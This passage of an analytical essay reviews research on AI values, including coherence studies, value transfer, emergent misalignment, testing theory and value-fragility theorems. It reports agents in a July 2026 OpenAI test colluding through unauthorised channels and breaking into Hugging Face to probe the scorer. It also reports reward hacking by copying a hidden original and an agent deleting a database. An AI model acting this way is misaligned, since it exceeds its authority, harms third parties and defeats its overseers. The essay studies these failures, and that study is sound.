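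The study weakens the claim that coherence simply grows with model size. Without reasoning, the smallest of three GPT-5.4 models scored 25.3%, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Letting them reason before answering raised the scores to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%. The researchers acknowledge that comparisons of size are hard to interpret because developers often train small models on the output of large ones.

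The ladders mostly cover everyday and political subjects. Twenty-nine are about US politics and policy and 15 are about personal finances, but only three are about personal freedom and one is about religion. The low scores on personal freedom and religion are therefore weak evidence about moral questions in general.

The small-target argument in *Value is Fragile* concerns minds that are dangerous because they relentlessly pursue a slightly wrong goal, which requires fairly coherent preferences. A model with incoherent preferences is harder to trust but would be worse at pursuing a goal relentlessly. Reasoning improves coherence, which suggests that developers shouldn't count on the incoherence lasting.

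### Heroes, angels and invented court cases

A more recent study compares how models describe themselves with their public failures. In *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) asked 22 models to rate themselves on 464 scales between opposite traits, such as kind and cruel. People had already rated 2,000 fictional characters on the same scales, and an earlier analysis had reduced those ratings to six dimensions, including one from fool to hero and another from angel to demon.

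The commercial models mostly described themselves as heroes and angels. GPT 5.0's closest matches included Data, the scrupulous android from *Star Trek*. Many open models gave weaker or contradictory descriptions. Qwen2.5-32B called itself traitorous and genocidal, and Qwen3-32B called itself both genocidal and focused.

These Qwen models' profiles are noisy, so an alarming word in one may be a careless answer, and it would be rash to conclude that the models are plotting anything. The researchers made a separate call for each trait pair and used human ratings to measure how well each model's traits fitted together. The commercial models scored between 0.76 and 0.87, while every open model scored below 0.5 and Qwen3-32B scored about zero.

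Prama and colleagues then compare the flattering profiles with failures documented in court records and the press. Nearly all the models described themselves as knowledgeable, yet a US court penalised lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT invented. Models also described themselves as kind and careful, but other research has found that assistants tend to tell users what they want to hear. The researchers also cite failures by AI agents, including one that deleted a company's database.

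These examples show that a good self-description doesn't guarantee good conduct, but they don't show how closely the two are related. The study didn't measure behaviour, so it has no failure rates for the 22 models. News reports are also more likely to cover spectacular failures and popular products. Even with a failure rate for every model, the ratings for knowledge could hardly have predicted which models failed more, because almost all the models gave themselves high marks. To test the link, a researcher would need a trait on which the models' self-ratings differ and a count of each model's failures on the same tasks.

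### Where some trust is reasonable

Of these measures, people's ratings of actual replies probably describe behaviour best, at least for the kinds of request they cover. The raters don't need a theory of a model's goals, and their judgements agree reasonably well with those of independent model judges. Contreras's 20 requests are a small sample, though, and finding out how a model handles medical emergencies would require replies about medical emergencies.

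Forced choices help predict other forced choices and, to some extent, large models' answers to hypothetical questions. Using value scores computed from models' free-text replies, Ye and colleagues could identify the safer of two models 87% of the time, but only on the benchmark that supplied those replies. Questionnaires may give a rough idea of how much padding a model adds to its answers, but on present evidence they aren't a good reason to believe it will be cautious.

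Han and colleagues offer experimental rather than correlational support. They made a model seek more power by changing its activations, which is better evidence that something like a value can guide conduct than any agreement between questionnaires. But the experiment shows what happens when researchers strengthen or weaken a value, and doesn't show which values will guide the model without that intervention.

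A count of questionnaire factors should therefore carry very little weight as an estimate of *d*, the number of ways an AI's goals could go ruinously wrong. Ye and colleagues' five factors deserve somewhat more weight because they describe the advice models give rather than how models describe themselves. But giving advice is a narrow kind of conduct, since a model can recommend patience to a user without ever facing a situation that tests its own patience.

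None of these studies gave a model the chance to do serious harm or gain lasting power. The closest were prompts designed to provoke harmful answers and a game with fictional victims. In an ordinary chat, a model loses almost nothing by being honest or accepting correction, so a model that valued honesty and correction would get the same ratings as one that merely found them convenient. The two would be easier to tell apart if being honest meant losing access to something the model needed for its goal.

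## Whether good values extend to untested cases

Developers can't put a model through every situation in which honesty might put it at a disadvantage, so they train it on some values in some situations and rely on that training to generalize to the rest. If training on a few values reliably produced the others too, the target would be easier to hit, regardless of how many factors a questionnaire had found.

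Liu's *may research note* (2026), a short report on unfinished work, distinguishes two ways good values can fail to extend to untested cases. A model may follow the values in its training but not others in the same spirit. Or it may follow a value in the setting where it learned it but not in another. For example, models that learned in chat to hold back when unsure about safety often take risky actions, such as permanently deleting emails, when software lets them act.

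### Training on one rule and testing the other eight

The note's experiments concern the first kind of failure. The researchers chose nine rules from documents in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set out how their models should behave. Three rules protect users' minds and relationships (one forbids affirming delusions), three forbid deception and three forbid discrimination.

For each rule, the researchers generated prompts that force a choice between the rule and some other value, such as the user's autonomy. The model wrote one reply that followed the rule and one that ignored it, and the researchers trained a copy of the model to prefer the first. They then tested each of the nine copies on new prompts for all nine rules. The transfer from rule *i* to rule *j* is

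transfer = (*a*ᵢⱼ − *a*₀ⱼ) / (1 − *a*₀ⱼ)

where *a*ᵢⱼ is how often the copy trained on rule *i* follows rule *j*, and *a*₀ⱼ is how often the original model follows it. Suppose the original model avoids white lies 60% of the time and a copy trained against stereotypes avoids them 70% of the time. Training has then closed a quarter of the gap to perfect behaviour, so the transfer is 0.25. A negative score means that training on one rule made the model worse at another. The scale is lopsided, because a fall of ten points counts as −0.25 from a starting rate of 60% but as −1 from a starting rate of 90%.

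Measuring transfer from each of nine rules to each of the others gives 72 scores. The main model was a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 2. When the researchers repeated the training on different random portions of the same data, the new scores had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the originals. When they trained a different model of similar size, the correlation was about 0.63. They also found significant correlations with two further models, one with 32 billion parameters, although the two 7-billion-parameter models from different families resembled each other less than the other pairs did.

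So the pattern of transfer depends partly on the rules and not just on one model's quirks. This is useful to optimists because a developer could use a cheap model to learn which values, when trained, tend to improve others. But these correlations measure how well two patterns match, not how much transfer there is. The rules that gain most from training against white lies could be the same in two models even if every gain were tiny.

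### Predicting transfer without training

Predicting transfer by looking inside the model would take even less work. For each rule, the researchers found a direction in the model's activations, much as Han and colleagues did for Schwartz's values. They then measured how similar each pair of directions was. This similarity had a correlation of 0.32 with transfer and predicted it better than a standard comparison of the rules' wording.

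The researchers use the 0.63 from training another model as a realistic ceiling, and 0.32 is about half of that. The gap looks larger when the figures are squared, since similarity accounts for about 10% of the variation in the ranking and another model's results account for about 40%.

Seventy-two pairs are also too few to estimate the figure precisely. Each rule appears in 16 of them, so they aren't independent, and even if they were, the 95% interval would run from roughly 0.1 to 0.5. The similarity between two directions is also the same in either order, so there are only 36 similarity scores for the 72 transfer scores. This method therefore could not predict, for example, that training against white lies would reduce stereotyping more than training against stereotyping would reduce white lies.

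All nine rules concern what a model tells a user, and the models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The researchers tried to widen the range of values with 21 statements from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that asked members of the public how AI should behave. They drew a two-dimensional map of the resulting directions, which separated duties to do good from duties to avoid harm, and values about individual users from values about society. The researchers chose the number of dimensions themselves, so the map isn't further evidence that the number of factors is small.

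The map shows only 20 of the 21 statements, omitting the one that AI shouldn't act in a way that threatens humanity. The researchers couldn't find its direction because the models refused to write replies that went against it. The refusals are a good sign, but they mean the note has no evidence on whether training on everyday rules strengthens or weakens the value that matters most in a catastrophe.

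### Unwanted movement

Training that spreads good values can also disturb values that were already right. Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, tried to measure how much changing one value shifts the others. They built a dataset of 29,568 scenario-value-action combinations, with scenarios from 12 countries and 11 areas of social life. Four models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini, judged the actions on a five-point scale before and after an attempt to change one of Schwartz's ten values.

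In most of the experiments, Chen and Shen made the attempt by putting two, four or eight examples in the prompt. For each scenario, they recorded how far every value had shifted, then correlated the shifts of each pair of values across scenarios. If conformity rose in the same scenarios as security, the two had a positive correlation. To combine all the correlations into a single score, the "tax", they squared them, added the squares, took the square root and adjusted for the number of values.

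The tax counts any joint movement, good or bad, because Chen and Shen see all unintended change as a loss of precision. For example, the tax would rise if training a model to be kinder also made it fairer, though an optimist would call that a benefit.

Chen and Shen emphasise that the movement is structured. Conformity, tradition and security, which are neighbours on Schwartz's circle, were often the values most tied to the others. Similar progress on the target value could also come with different amounts of movement in other values. At two points in one training run, a small Qwen model had gained 0.105 and 0.109 on its target, but the tax, which measures that other movement, was 0.134 at the first point and 0.158 at the second.

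The published formula for the tax, taken literally, can't give a score below 1, because each value's shifts correlate perfectly with themselves. The reported scores lie between 0.09 and 0.16, so the calculation must have left out those self-correlations. On any natural reading of that adjustment, the scores imply that the shifts of two different values typically had a correlation below 0.2, so values moved together only weakly in these experiments. That limits the collateral damage from changing one value, but it also means that changing one value did little to shift the others in the same direction.

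Sometimes even the target value didn't move as intended. When Chen and Shen tried to make GPT-4o-mini care less about stimulation, the value moved in the wrong direction whether they used two, four or eight examples. They also used two methods to train the Qwen model to care less about power. Training on pairs of better and worse answers moved the value by up to 0.125, on a scale where judgements run from −1 to 1. Training on good answers alone moved it by at most 0.029 in the intended direction and at one point by 0.081 in the wrong direction, and it ended almost exactly where it started.

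These were mild interventions, and the models only judged descriptions of what people might do. Stronger training could move values together much more.

### When bad behaviour spreads

The clearest evidence that the effects of training can spread widely comes from training on something bad. In the experiments on bad code mentioned earlier, models trained on one narrow skill went on to praise Hitler in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

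The optimists' argument from correlated errors predicts something like emergent misalignment, because it implies that one change can improve or damage many values at once. Emergent misalignment is therefore evidence that values can extend to untested cases, but it gives no reason to think that only good values do. It also doesn't show that they extend to every case, since a model that starts praising dictators may still be honest when asked for directions.

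Developers can notice a badly damaged model more easily when the damage spreads widely. If training on bad code only made a model write bad code, testers would have to examine its code to find the problem. But the same training can also make a model praise Hitler, and then almost any conversation might reveal the problem. The dangerous case is a small error that spreads to situations like the ones that caused it but not to ordinary conversation.

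Developers can reward bad behaviour by accident. In its technical report on the July 2026 intrusion, OpenAI describes an AI agent that had to rebuild a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it. The copy matched the original perfectly, so the scoring program gave a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely in future.

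### A value or the style that came with it

A model may draw the wrong generalisation from good examples. Suppose an assistant sees its user repeatedly choose doctors who take time to explain the options, and all of them are family doctors. The assistant could conclude that the user wants clear explanations or wants family doctors. The two conclusions lead to different recommendations only when a specialist explains things well or a family doctor doesn't.

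Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, turned this example into an experiment with 11 values, such as justice and avoiding harm, and 20 surface preferences, such as formal or informal language. In each trial, a model first read 5, 20 or 40 choices made by an imaginary user. The user always preferred one value together with one style, for example avoiding harm in formal language over justice in informal language.

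The researchers then swapped the styles. The model had to predict whether the same user would choose harm avoidance written informally or justice written formally. It would predict the first if it had picked up the value and the second if it had picked up the style.

On average, the nine models followed the value 30% of the time, and all nine scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones. Telling the models to generalise from the underlying value raised the average only to 33%, and asking them to reason first lowered it to 25%, apparently because their reasoning kept mentioning the style.

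Results also varied between values. The models followed the user's preferred value 51% of the time when it was tradition and 42% of the time when it was universalism. Going from 5 examples to 40 made almost no difference. This makes sense, because value and style went together in every example, so adding more gave no further evidence about which one mattered.

The result is less bad for alignment than it sounds, because the examples fit both explanations equally well and so there was no correct answer. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't always reasonable to predict the choice that fits the value. They found that people were very good at matching options to values, but they told those people which value or combination to look for. Nobody gave people the models' task, so we don't know whether people would have scored much above 30%.

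The models were also predicting someone else's choices from examples in a prompt, not acquiring values through training. They date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may do better. When told which values the options represented, the models matched the options accurately, so they seem to recognize the values without inferring that these explain a user's choices.

Ashkinaze and colleagues point out that a perfect overlap between value and style is the worst case. Adding a few choices that separated the two might have helped these models, just as moving the coin in a few levels helped the video-game player, but the researchers didn't test that. In the approval-seeking example, adding such choices would mean finding cases where the raters approve of the wrong reply and then correcting the raters.

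### How many requirements to test

If developers can't be sure what a model has generalised, they can test it on requirements that weren't used in its training. In *Alignment via Generalization* (2026), Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua work out how many such tests are enough. Their framework, *Aligned-PAC learning*, extends *PAC learning* (for "probably approximately correct"), a branch of mathematics about how much data a learner needs to do well on new data.

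Ordinary PAC learning uses many examples to meet one goal, while Aligned-PAC has many requirements. Each requirement consists of a measure of failure, a set of situations and a limit on how much failure is acceptable. For a self-driving car, one requirement might be to drive smoothly on ordinary roads and another to avoid collisions in rare emergencies. With a single average score, smoother driving on ordinary roads could make up for worse reactions in emergencies. Separate requirements prevent this because driving more smoothly than required doesn't offset a failure to avoid collisions.

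Suppose there is a large population of requirements, and a developer wants to know whether a finished model violates more than a small share ε of them by a clear margin. The developer draws requirements at random, tests each on a few situations, and accepts the model only if it passes every test. A model that violates more than ε of the requirements will be accepted with probability at most δ if the number of requirements in the test is at least

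*n* = 2 ln(1/δ) / ε

rounded up. With δ = 5%, the formula gives these numbers:

| Largest acceptable share of violated requirements | Requirements to test |
|---|---|
| 5% | 120 |
| 1% | 600 |
| 0.1% | 5,992 |

The 2 in the formula allows for tests that miss violations. If failure is scored from 0 to 1 and the margin is 0.1, 35 situations per requirement are enough to detect a clear violation at least half the time. When 1% of requirements are clearly violated, each test therefore has at least a 1 in 200 chance of finding a violation. The chance that 600 tests all find nothing is at most 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or about 5%.

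The formula does not depend on the size of the model or on how many dimensions its values have, so a model whose values vary in a hundred ways needs no more tests than one whose values vary in five. The number of factors therefore matters much less for checking a model than it seemed to matter for training one.

The formula also bears on the small-target argument. Even if acceptable goals are rare, a developer can recognise one with a manageable number of tests, provided that training produces one and the assumptions hold. The 5% is the chance that a bad model passes, not the chance that a model that has passed is bad. If only one candidate in a thousand is good, about 50 bad ones will pass for every good one. But the number of requirements grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so reducing δ from 5% to one in a million raises it from 600 to 2,764. Good models that pass would then outnumber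 bad ones that pass by about a thousand to one.

The most important assumption is that the test requirements are independent random draws from the same population as the requirements the model will face later. Testing 600 requirements about chat provides evidence only about chat, and testing 600 near-copies of one requirement provides hardly more evidence than testing one. The developer must also choose the model before seeing the results. If a model fails and the developer repairs it, the repaired model needs a new set of tests.

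A scheming model would break the link in another way, because test situations would differ from later ones in the one respect that affected its behavior. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua don't claim to have solved how to choose the right population. They suggest that an AI could propose requirements, but warn that it might share blind spots with the model it is testing.

They leave open how many requirements a model has to meet in training before it will meet new ones, a question Liu's note tries to investigate by experiment. They prove that a method related to boosting can satisfy all the training requirements at once by repeatedly giving more weight to those a model still fails. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of requirements. The proof assumes that some single model meets nearly every requirement by a margin, and that training can find a good enough model for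 every weighting. Someone who accepts the small-target argument would dispute the second assumption, and the proof doesn't extend to unseen requirements even if both are true.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models, running with reduced safeguards, could break into software. The agents were supposed to work alone and without open access to the internet. Some found a way to communicate, and many then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to.

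According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. The attack seems to have grown out of an effort to cheat on the test. The agents could already produce the expected answers, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had found them. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal answers.

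OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the scoring program made no such check, so the effort had no effect on the agents' scores. The report lists four things that contributed to their behaviour: cheating for reward, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and a tendency to adopt goals from other agents. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

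It is hard to imagine a value questionnaire that asks what a model would do in this situation, with an impossible task, a great deal of time, a mistaken belief about the scoring and hundreds of other agents urging it on. OpenAI calls this an "outlier scenario" involving a rare combination of events. That is a fair description, but a deployed AI will meet many rare combinations, and testers can't list them all in advance. A random sample of ordinary tasks, however large, would probably have missed this one.

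Asking these agents about only one part of the situation, such as unauthorised access, might have produced a reassuring answer, because they could have answered correctly. Some recognised just before taking part that attacking another company was outside their task. One described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" and possibly risky, but went on because it might lead to a solution. Another stopped because its instructions didn't cover real systems outside the test, but resumed when a different agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

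Some of the behaviour came from training. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it believes this led agents to invent their own channels when they didn't have one. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication and attempts to get around the limits of a task both became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model in the incident. Cooperation and persistence are useful, but here they extended to an untested case without the restraint that should have come with them.

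The incident is much weaker evidence of what the agents valued. Their behaviour would fit a model that cares most about passing tests, or one that cares about staying within its instructions but not enough to resist pressure from other agents or a habit of never giving up. Neither report gives good evidence that the agents wanted power or wished anyone harm, and their apparent focus on scoring is some evidence against both motives.

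The 700 agents were copies of a few models and influenced one another, so they don't count as 700 independent pieces of evidence. One unreleased model was responsible for most of the activity. In a factor study, the agents would fill only a few rows of the table. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched in the tests never joined the discussion, but that isn't evidence of restraint if they never found it.

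METR's team spent only six days at OpenAI and read about 1,300 transcripts with the help of AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. Its remit did not cover events in training, so the account of where the behaviour came from is OpenAI's own. Both reports rely heavily on the written reasoning of the agents under investigation, which may not give the real causes of their behaviour.

After the incident, OpenAI repeated the cybersecurity tests with the instructions and software used in its public products. In preliminary experiments, the model's tendency to break into systems outside the task could fall by a factor of more than 100. This is reassuring for users of those products, but a researcher who measured the model's values only under its public instructions could have missed nearly all of the behaviour that appeared in July.

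## How much a small unmeasured error would cost

Every study of a model's values leaves something out, and even a small difference in the part left out can do a great deal of harm. Even if a few factors explained 95% of the differences between models, the other 5% might not be safe to ignore, because explained variance measures how much models differ rather than how much harm those differences can do.

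Suppose researchers score models from 0 to 10 on how wordy they are and on how readily they would override a safety system to finish a task. Wordiness scores typically lie 3 points from the average, and each point causes users one unit of harm. Override scores typically lie only 0.3 points from the average, but each point causes a thousand units. If the two are unrelated, wordiness accounts for 99% of the variance in the raw scores. Yet a typical difference in override scores causes 300 units of harm, compared with 3 for wordiness.

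### Why a nearly correct goal might go badly wrong

In a separate essay, Carlsmith asks whether there is a formal argument for value fragility. The closest he has found is an extreme version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

A nearly correct goal and the correct one mostly agree about familiar options, so a mind that chooses among those does well by both. A far more capable mind searches a much larger set, including options no human has considered, and the two goals may be unrelated there. If they are, the option that scores highest on the nearly correct goal is no better, by the correct one, than a random arrangement of matter, which is worth almost nothing to anyone.

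Carlsmith borrows a comparison from the blogger Scott Alexander. On part of the San Francisco rail network, all the lines follow the same track, so it doesn't matter which one you take. Further out, one line ends in Richmond and another in Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map. Similarly, stealing from the poor is wrong under different moral theories, but the best use of a galaxy varies greatly from one theory to another.

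Carlsmith warns that this argument is incomplete, because someone still has to explain when and why the agreement breaks down, and it doesn't always. Suppose a million options are scored on a correct goal and a nearly correct one, and the scores follow a two-dimensional bell curve with a correlation of 0.9. The option that scores best on the nearly correct goal will be about 4.9 standard deviations above average on it, and on average about 4.4 above average on the correct one. Searching harder raises both scores. For value to collapse, the relationship between the goals has to change among the extreme options, and researchers can't tell whether it will from a correlation measured with ordinary questions.

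The argument also sets no minimum size for a fatal difference in values, so it applies to people as well as AIs. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with a universe of endlessly repeated bliss, which Yudkowsky considers nearly worthless. If every slight difference were fatal, most people would be a catastrophe by one another's standards. Carlsmith thinks many people would do far better than a machine that only maximizes paperclips. That seems right, though nobody has seen what a person would do with unlimited power.

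Carlsmith also passes on a point from the AI researcher Katja Grace, that Yudkowsky's examples are quite specific kinds of "slightly different". The mind that never gets bored, for instance, lacks a value altogether rather than holding it a little too weakly.

### Six goods and six units

Whether a missing value ruins everything depends on how values combine. Suppose there are six units of resources to divide among six goods, such as health, freedom and friendship. Humans would give each good one unit. An AI that cares about only five of them would give those five 1.2 units each and the sixth nothing.

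If total value is the product of the six amounts, the AI's mistake reduces it from 1 to 1.2⁵ × 0 = 0. If total value is the sum of their square roots, the same mistake reduces it from 6 to 5 × √1.2, or about 5.48, a loss of 9%.

An AI might also underrate the sixth good instead of ignoring it. In the table, the AI combines goods in the same way as humans do, except that it gives the sixth a lower weight. (The weight is an exponent in the product and a multiplier in the sum.)

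| AI's weight on the sixth good | Value left if goods multiply | Value left if square roots add |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 27% | 93% |
| 0 | 0% | 91% |

Even if the total value is the product of six goods, halving the weight on one of them lowers that total by only about a sixth. The loss is disastrous when one good gets almost no weight, which is a very large error about that good even though it is a small error across the whole list.

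### When an omission costs everything

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out when leaving something out of a robot's goal can do unlimited damage. In their model, humans want more of each of several attributes of the world, but resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. The robot pursues a fixed goal that includes only some of these attributes.

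They prove that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the robot's goal ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could reduce one of these attributes a little, spend the freed resources on something its goal includes, and get a higher score.

A neglected attribute can fall to its minimum without doing great damage. In the six-goods example the minimum is zero, and the sum of square roots still falls by only 9%. The damage has no limit only if two more conditions hold: moving the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad by human standards, and at least one neglected attribute can fall very low. Diminishing returns on each attribute are enough for the first condition, given some technical assumptions. One of those assumptions is that value is a sum over the attributes, so adding values instead of multiplying them does not limit the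 damage if a neglected good can turn into a serious harm.

In the paper's example, a company ranks posts for its users. The company cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but its ranking system maximises only the first two. Total value rises at first and then drops below where it started.

Under the published formula, though, this loss is limited. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, so the system does best by raising revenue and engagement to about 7.1 each and leaving diversity and well-being at zero. The four attributes then total 14.1, out of a possible 20. Because the attributes are squared, very negative well-being counts as much toward the 100 as very positive well-being, so the system has no reason to push it below zero. Whether an AI leaves a neglected value at zero or actively harms it depends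 on what the AI gains from the harm, which differs between values.

The theorem applies no matter how many attributes the goal includes, as long as it omits one that can fall far enough. It doesn't cover a goal that gives every attribute some weight, so it applies to an AI that lacks a value but not to one that holds all the right values imprecisely.

### A one per cent error with the worst possible result

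An AI can also go wrong by caring about the right things for the wrong reasons. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she dislikes them, the assistant should look for healthier ice cream, but if it wrongly concludes that she enjoys them, it will cook more vegetables.

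Their mathematical example has three states. The AI gets no reward in ordinary life. It loses 1 unit of reward per step in a preparatory state, which leads to a goal state. The goal state gives a large reward and returns the AI to ordinary life. Getting from ordinary life to the preparatory state depends on luck and takes a long time.

Suppose the reward is 100 and the chance of moving on from ordinary life is 1 in 1,000 per step. A full round takes about 1,002 steps and earns 99, or roughly 0.1 per step. Suppose also that the AI mistakenly values the preparatory state itself at 0.2 per step instead of −1. By its estimate, staying there forever is better than going round, so it never leaves. Its true average is then −1 per step, the lowest possible. The error was 1.2 on a scale from −1 to 100, or about 1%.

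Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of this confusion, however slight, produces the worst outcome if the reward is large enough and the wait is long enough. They also show that a common method of learning goals from people's choices can cause the confusion, because people choose many things for what they lead to.

The theorem covers only this three-state example, but Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures in tasks where the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and unpleasant but useful states are easy to stay in. So a tiny error can be as bad as any error, but nobody knows how often real tasks meet these conditions.

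Value questionnaires are poorly suited to finding such errors. Thoroughness and professionalism, two of the most common values in Huang and colleagues' catalogue, are normally means to something else. A model that treated them as ends in themselves would get the same labels in most conversations.

### Is human value more like a product or a sum?

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) ask how good the future would be if humanity survived but nobody seriously tried to bring about the best outcome. They suggest that value often behaves like a product of several factors. For example, a future full of happy, free clones could fall far short of the ideal because it lacks diversity.

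In the toy model, a future's value is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03 and a future at the 99.9th percentile is worth 0.48. Only about 1.5% of futures are worth at least half that, or 0.24.

The average is 0.5⁵, or 1 in 32, the same as the target formula gave for five dimensions. Having few factors helps here too, but these factors determine how good a future is, not how models' answers differ.

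Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that adding values up doesn't make the best futures easy to reach either. If value grows in proportion to the resources that go into good things, a civilisation would have to use most of the resources it could ever reach, and probably in a very particular way, because the best uses may be far better than ordinary good ones. If value has an upper limit, scale matters less, but on many such views good and bad things count separately, so a small proportion of bad things can cancel most of the good. They find that a near-best future is easy to reach on only a narrow group of views, which they consider implausible.

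However, they measure futures against the best one humanity could realistically achieve. A future with half that value can still be wonderful for everyone in it. They describe one with a hundred billion happy, free people and hardly any suffering, then list ways it might still fall far short. Most people would consider the goals of an AI that produced this future acceptable. Their argument therefore supports value fragility more than it supports the prediction of a catastrophe. Anyone who uses it to defend the small-target argument has to say which standard of "acceptable" they mean.

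Human value is probably a mixture of multipliers and ingredients. Consciousness looks like a multiplier, because without it there may be nobody for whom anything else is good. Most other goods look more like ingredients, which people can trade against one another. If so, the number of multipliers matters much more than the total number of values.

### How much information a safe goal needs

The cost of errors also depends on how much a designer has to tell the AI. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study a very capable AI that fully understands its environment and pursues a fixed goal concerned only with outcomes. To avoid a catastrophe, the goal must contain a minimum amount of information about human preferences:

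bits needed ≥ *D* / *p*

Here *D* compares the value the designer insists on with the value the AI would produce by pursuing a goal unrelated to human preferences. It is larger when good outcomes are rarer. *p* is the chance that a capable AI could bring about the single most achievable outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. Dividing by *p* reflects the need for backup plans. The designer can't know in advance which good outcomes will be possible, so the goal has to be right about many of them.

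Suppose the designer requires a value of 0.5, an unrelated goal would yield 0.001 (with an allowance for its variability), and *p* is one in a million. *D* is then about 4 bits, and the goal needs at least 4 million bits, about as much as the text of a novel. Marklund and colleagues expect it to need far more in practice. They suggest that describing one safe outcome for a programming assistant might take terabytes, and that the designer might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

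The theorem assumes that knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. If values had few dimensions, one would expect the opposite. In a second version of the theorem, outcomes fall into groups of equal value, and the AI can generalise perfectly within each group. Marklund and colleagues argue that *p* could still be tiny. But every outcome belongs to one of the groups, so with *N* groups *p* can't be smaller than 1/*N*.

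The number of dimensions could greatly affect how many bits the theorem requires. Five dimensions with ten levels each define 100,000 groups, so with *D* = 4 the theorem would require at most 400,000 bits. A hundred such dimensions would allow up to 10¹⁰⁰ groups, and the requirement could be impossible to meet. A low requirement wouldn't prove that a safe goal is easy to specify, but the theorem would no longer show that specifying one is hopeless. However, the relevant dimensions are those of human preferences about every outcome a powerful AI might cause, while the factor studies measured how models answer questions about ordinary outcomes.

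### Values that return because they are useful

An AI doesn't have to value something for its own sake to produce some of it. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips still needs accurate beliefs, new mathematics and better engineering. So its history might contain much that humans would find interesting, even if nobody designed it to value novelty.

If the AI in the six-goods example provides even 0.1 units of the sixth good because that good is useful, the product is 0.23 instead of 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem also does not cover such cases, because it assumes that cutting a neglected attribute always frees resources for the others. A machine that needs research would not free resources by cutting it.

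But a value that is useful to an AI can stop being useful. Yudkowsky's paperclip machine stops exploring once further improvements are too small to be worth the effort. If the sixth good then shrinks to 0.01 units, the product is back to about 0.02. Other values may never be useful to a powerful mind. Kindness helps an agent that needs partners or fears retaliation, but an AI that could do without humans would have neither reason to be kind to them. It is also unclear whether the paperclip machine would be conscious, so there might be nobody to enjoy its discoveries. The reply probably removes novelty and accurate belief from the list of values an AI must be given, but the most important values stay on it.

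### Optimising less

Carlsmith's mechanism depends on a mind that searches far beyond familiar options, so a developer could try to limit the search. Suppose each of six goods starts with 0.8 units of resources, another 1.2 units are unused, and total value is the product of the six amounts. Total value is then 0.26. An AI that spends the unused resources on the five goods it favours raises the total to 0.97. If it then moves half of the sixth good's resources to the other five, the total falls to 0.70. If it moves all of them, the total falls to zero.

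In the paper with the information theorem, Marklund and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information a designer can convey, there is some goal and some level of optimisation that does better than the starting point. In their proof, a penalty for straying from a baseline way of acting limits the AI. Developers do something similar when they keep a model close to its original version during training or stop training early.

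The result guarantees that a good level exists, but not that anyone can find it or that the gain is large. In the six-goods example, a developer who had never thought of the sixth good would see the other five still growing while total value fell. Limiting an AI also limits what it can achieve, and Marklund and colleagues consider this an open problem. They add that today's systems don't explicitly pursue a goal of this kind once people are using them, but that it is uncertain whether they might behave as if they did.

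Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a more targeted limit, in which the robot leaves every attribute outside its goal unchanged. Any gain by the robot's own standard is then a real gain, if its goal is correct about the attributes it covers. In the six-goods example, the total would stay at 0.97. This limit is difficult to apply because the robot must protect things that nobody has listed for it.

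### Correcting the goal along the way

Humans can also change the goal when they see something going wrong. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extend their model so that a human watches the robot and can regularly replace its goal or switch it off. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the robot could destroy a great deal of a neglected attribute for a tiny gain elsewhere, so the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once.

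The prospects improve if the robot is efficient, meaning it sacrifices an unlisted attribute only when it can put the freed resources to use. The human then gives it a goal made up of the attributes where extra resources would currently do the most good, and changes the goal as the situation changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that every step is an improvement as long as the robot moves slowly enough for the human to keep up. If the robot also leaves unlisted attributes alone, and the human chooses suitable goals, the process eventually reaches the best possible state.

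This is a strong answer to the claim that designers must get everything right in advance. Marklund and colleagues' theorem doesn't contradict it, because the theorem applies to goals that never change, and they call continual updating a promising remedy whose limits nobody has yet worked out.

But correction works only if people notice the loss, and most of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples are flaws that people living with them might never notice. The robot must also be slow compared with its overseers, which the 700 agents in the Hugging Face intrusion were not. Above all, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out, the robot must not interfere with the human's ability to change its goal.

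### Aiming at a narrower target

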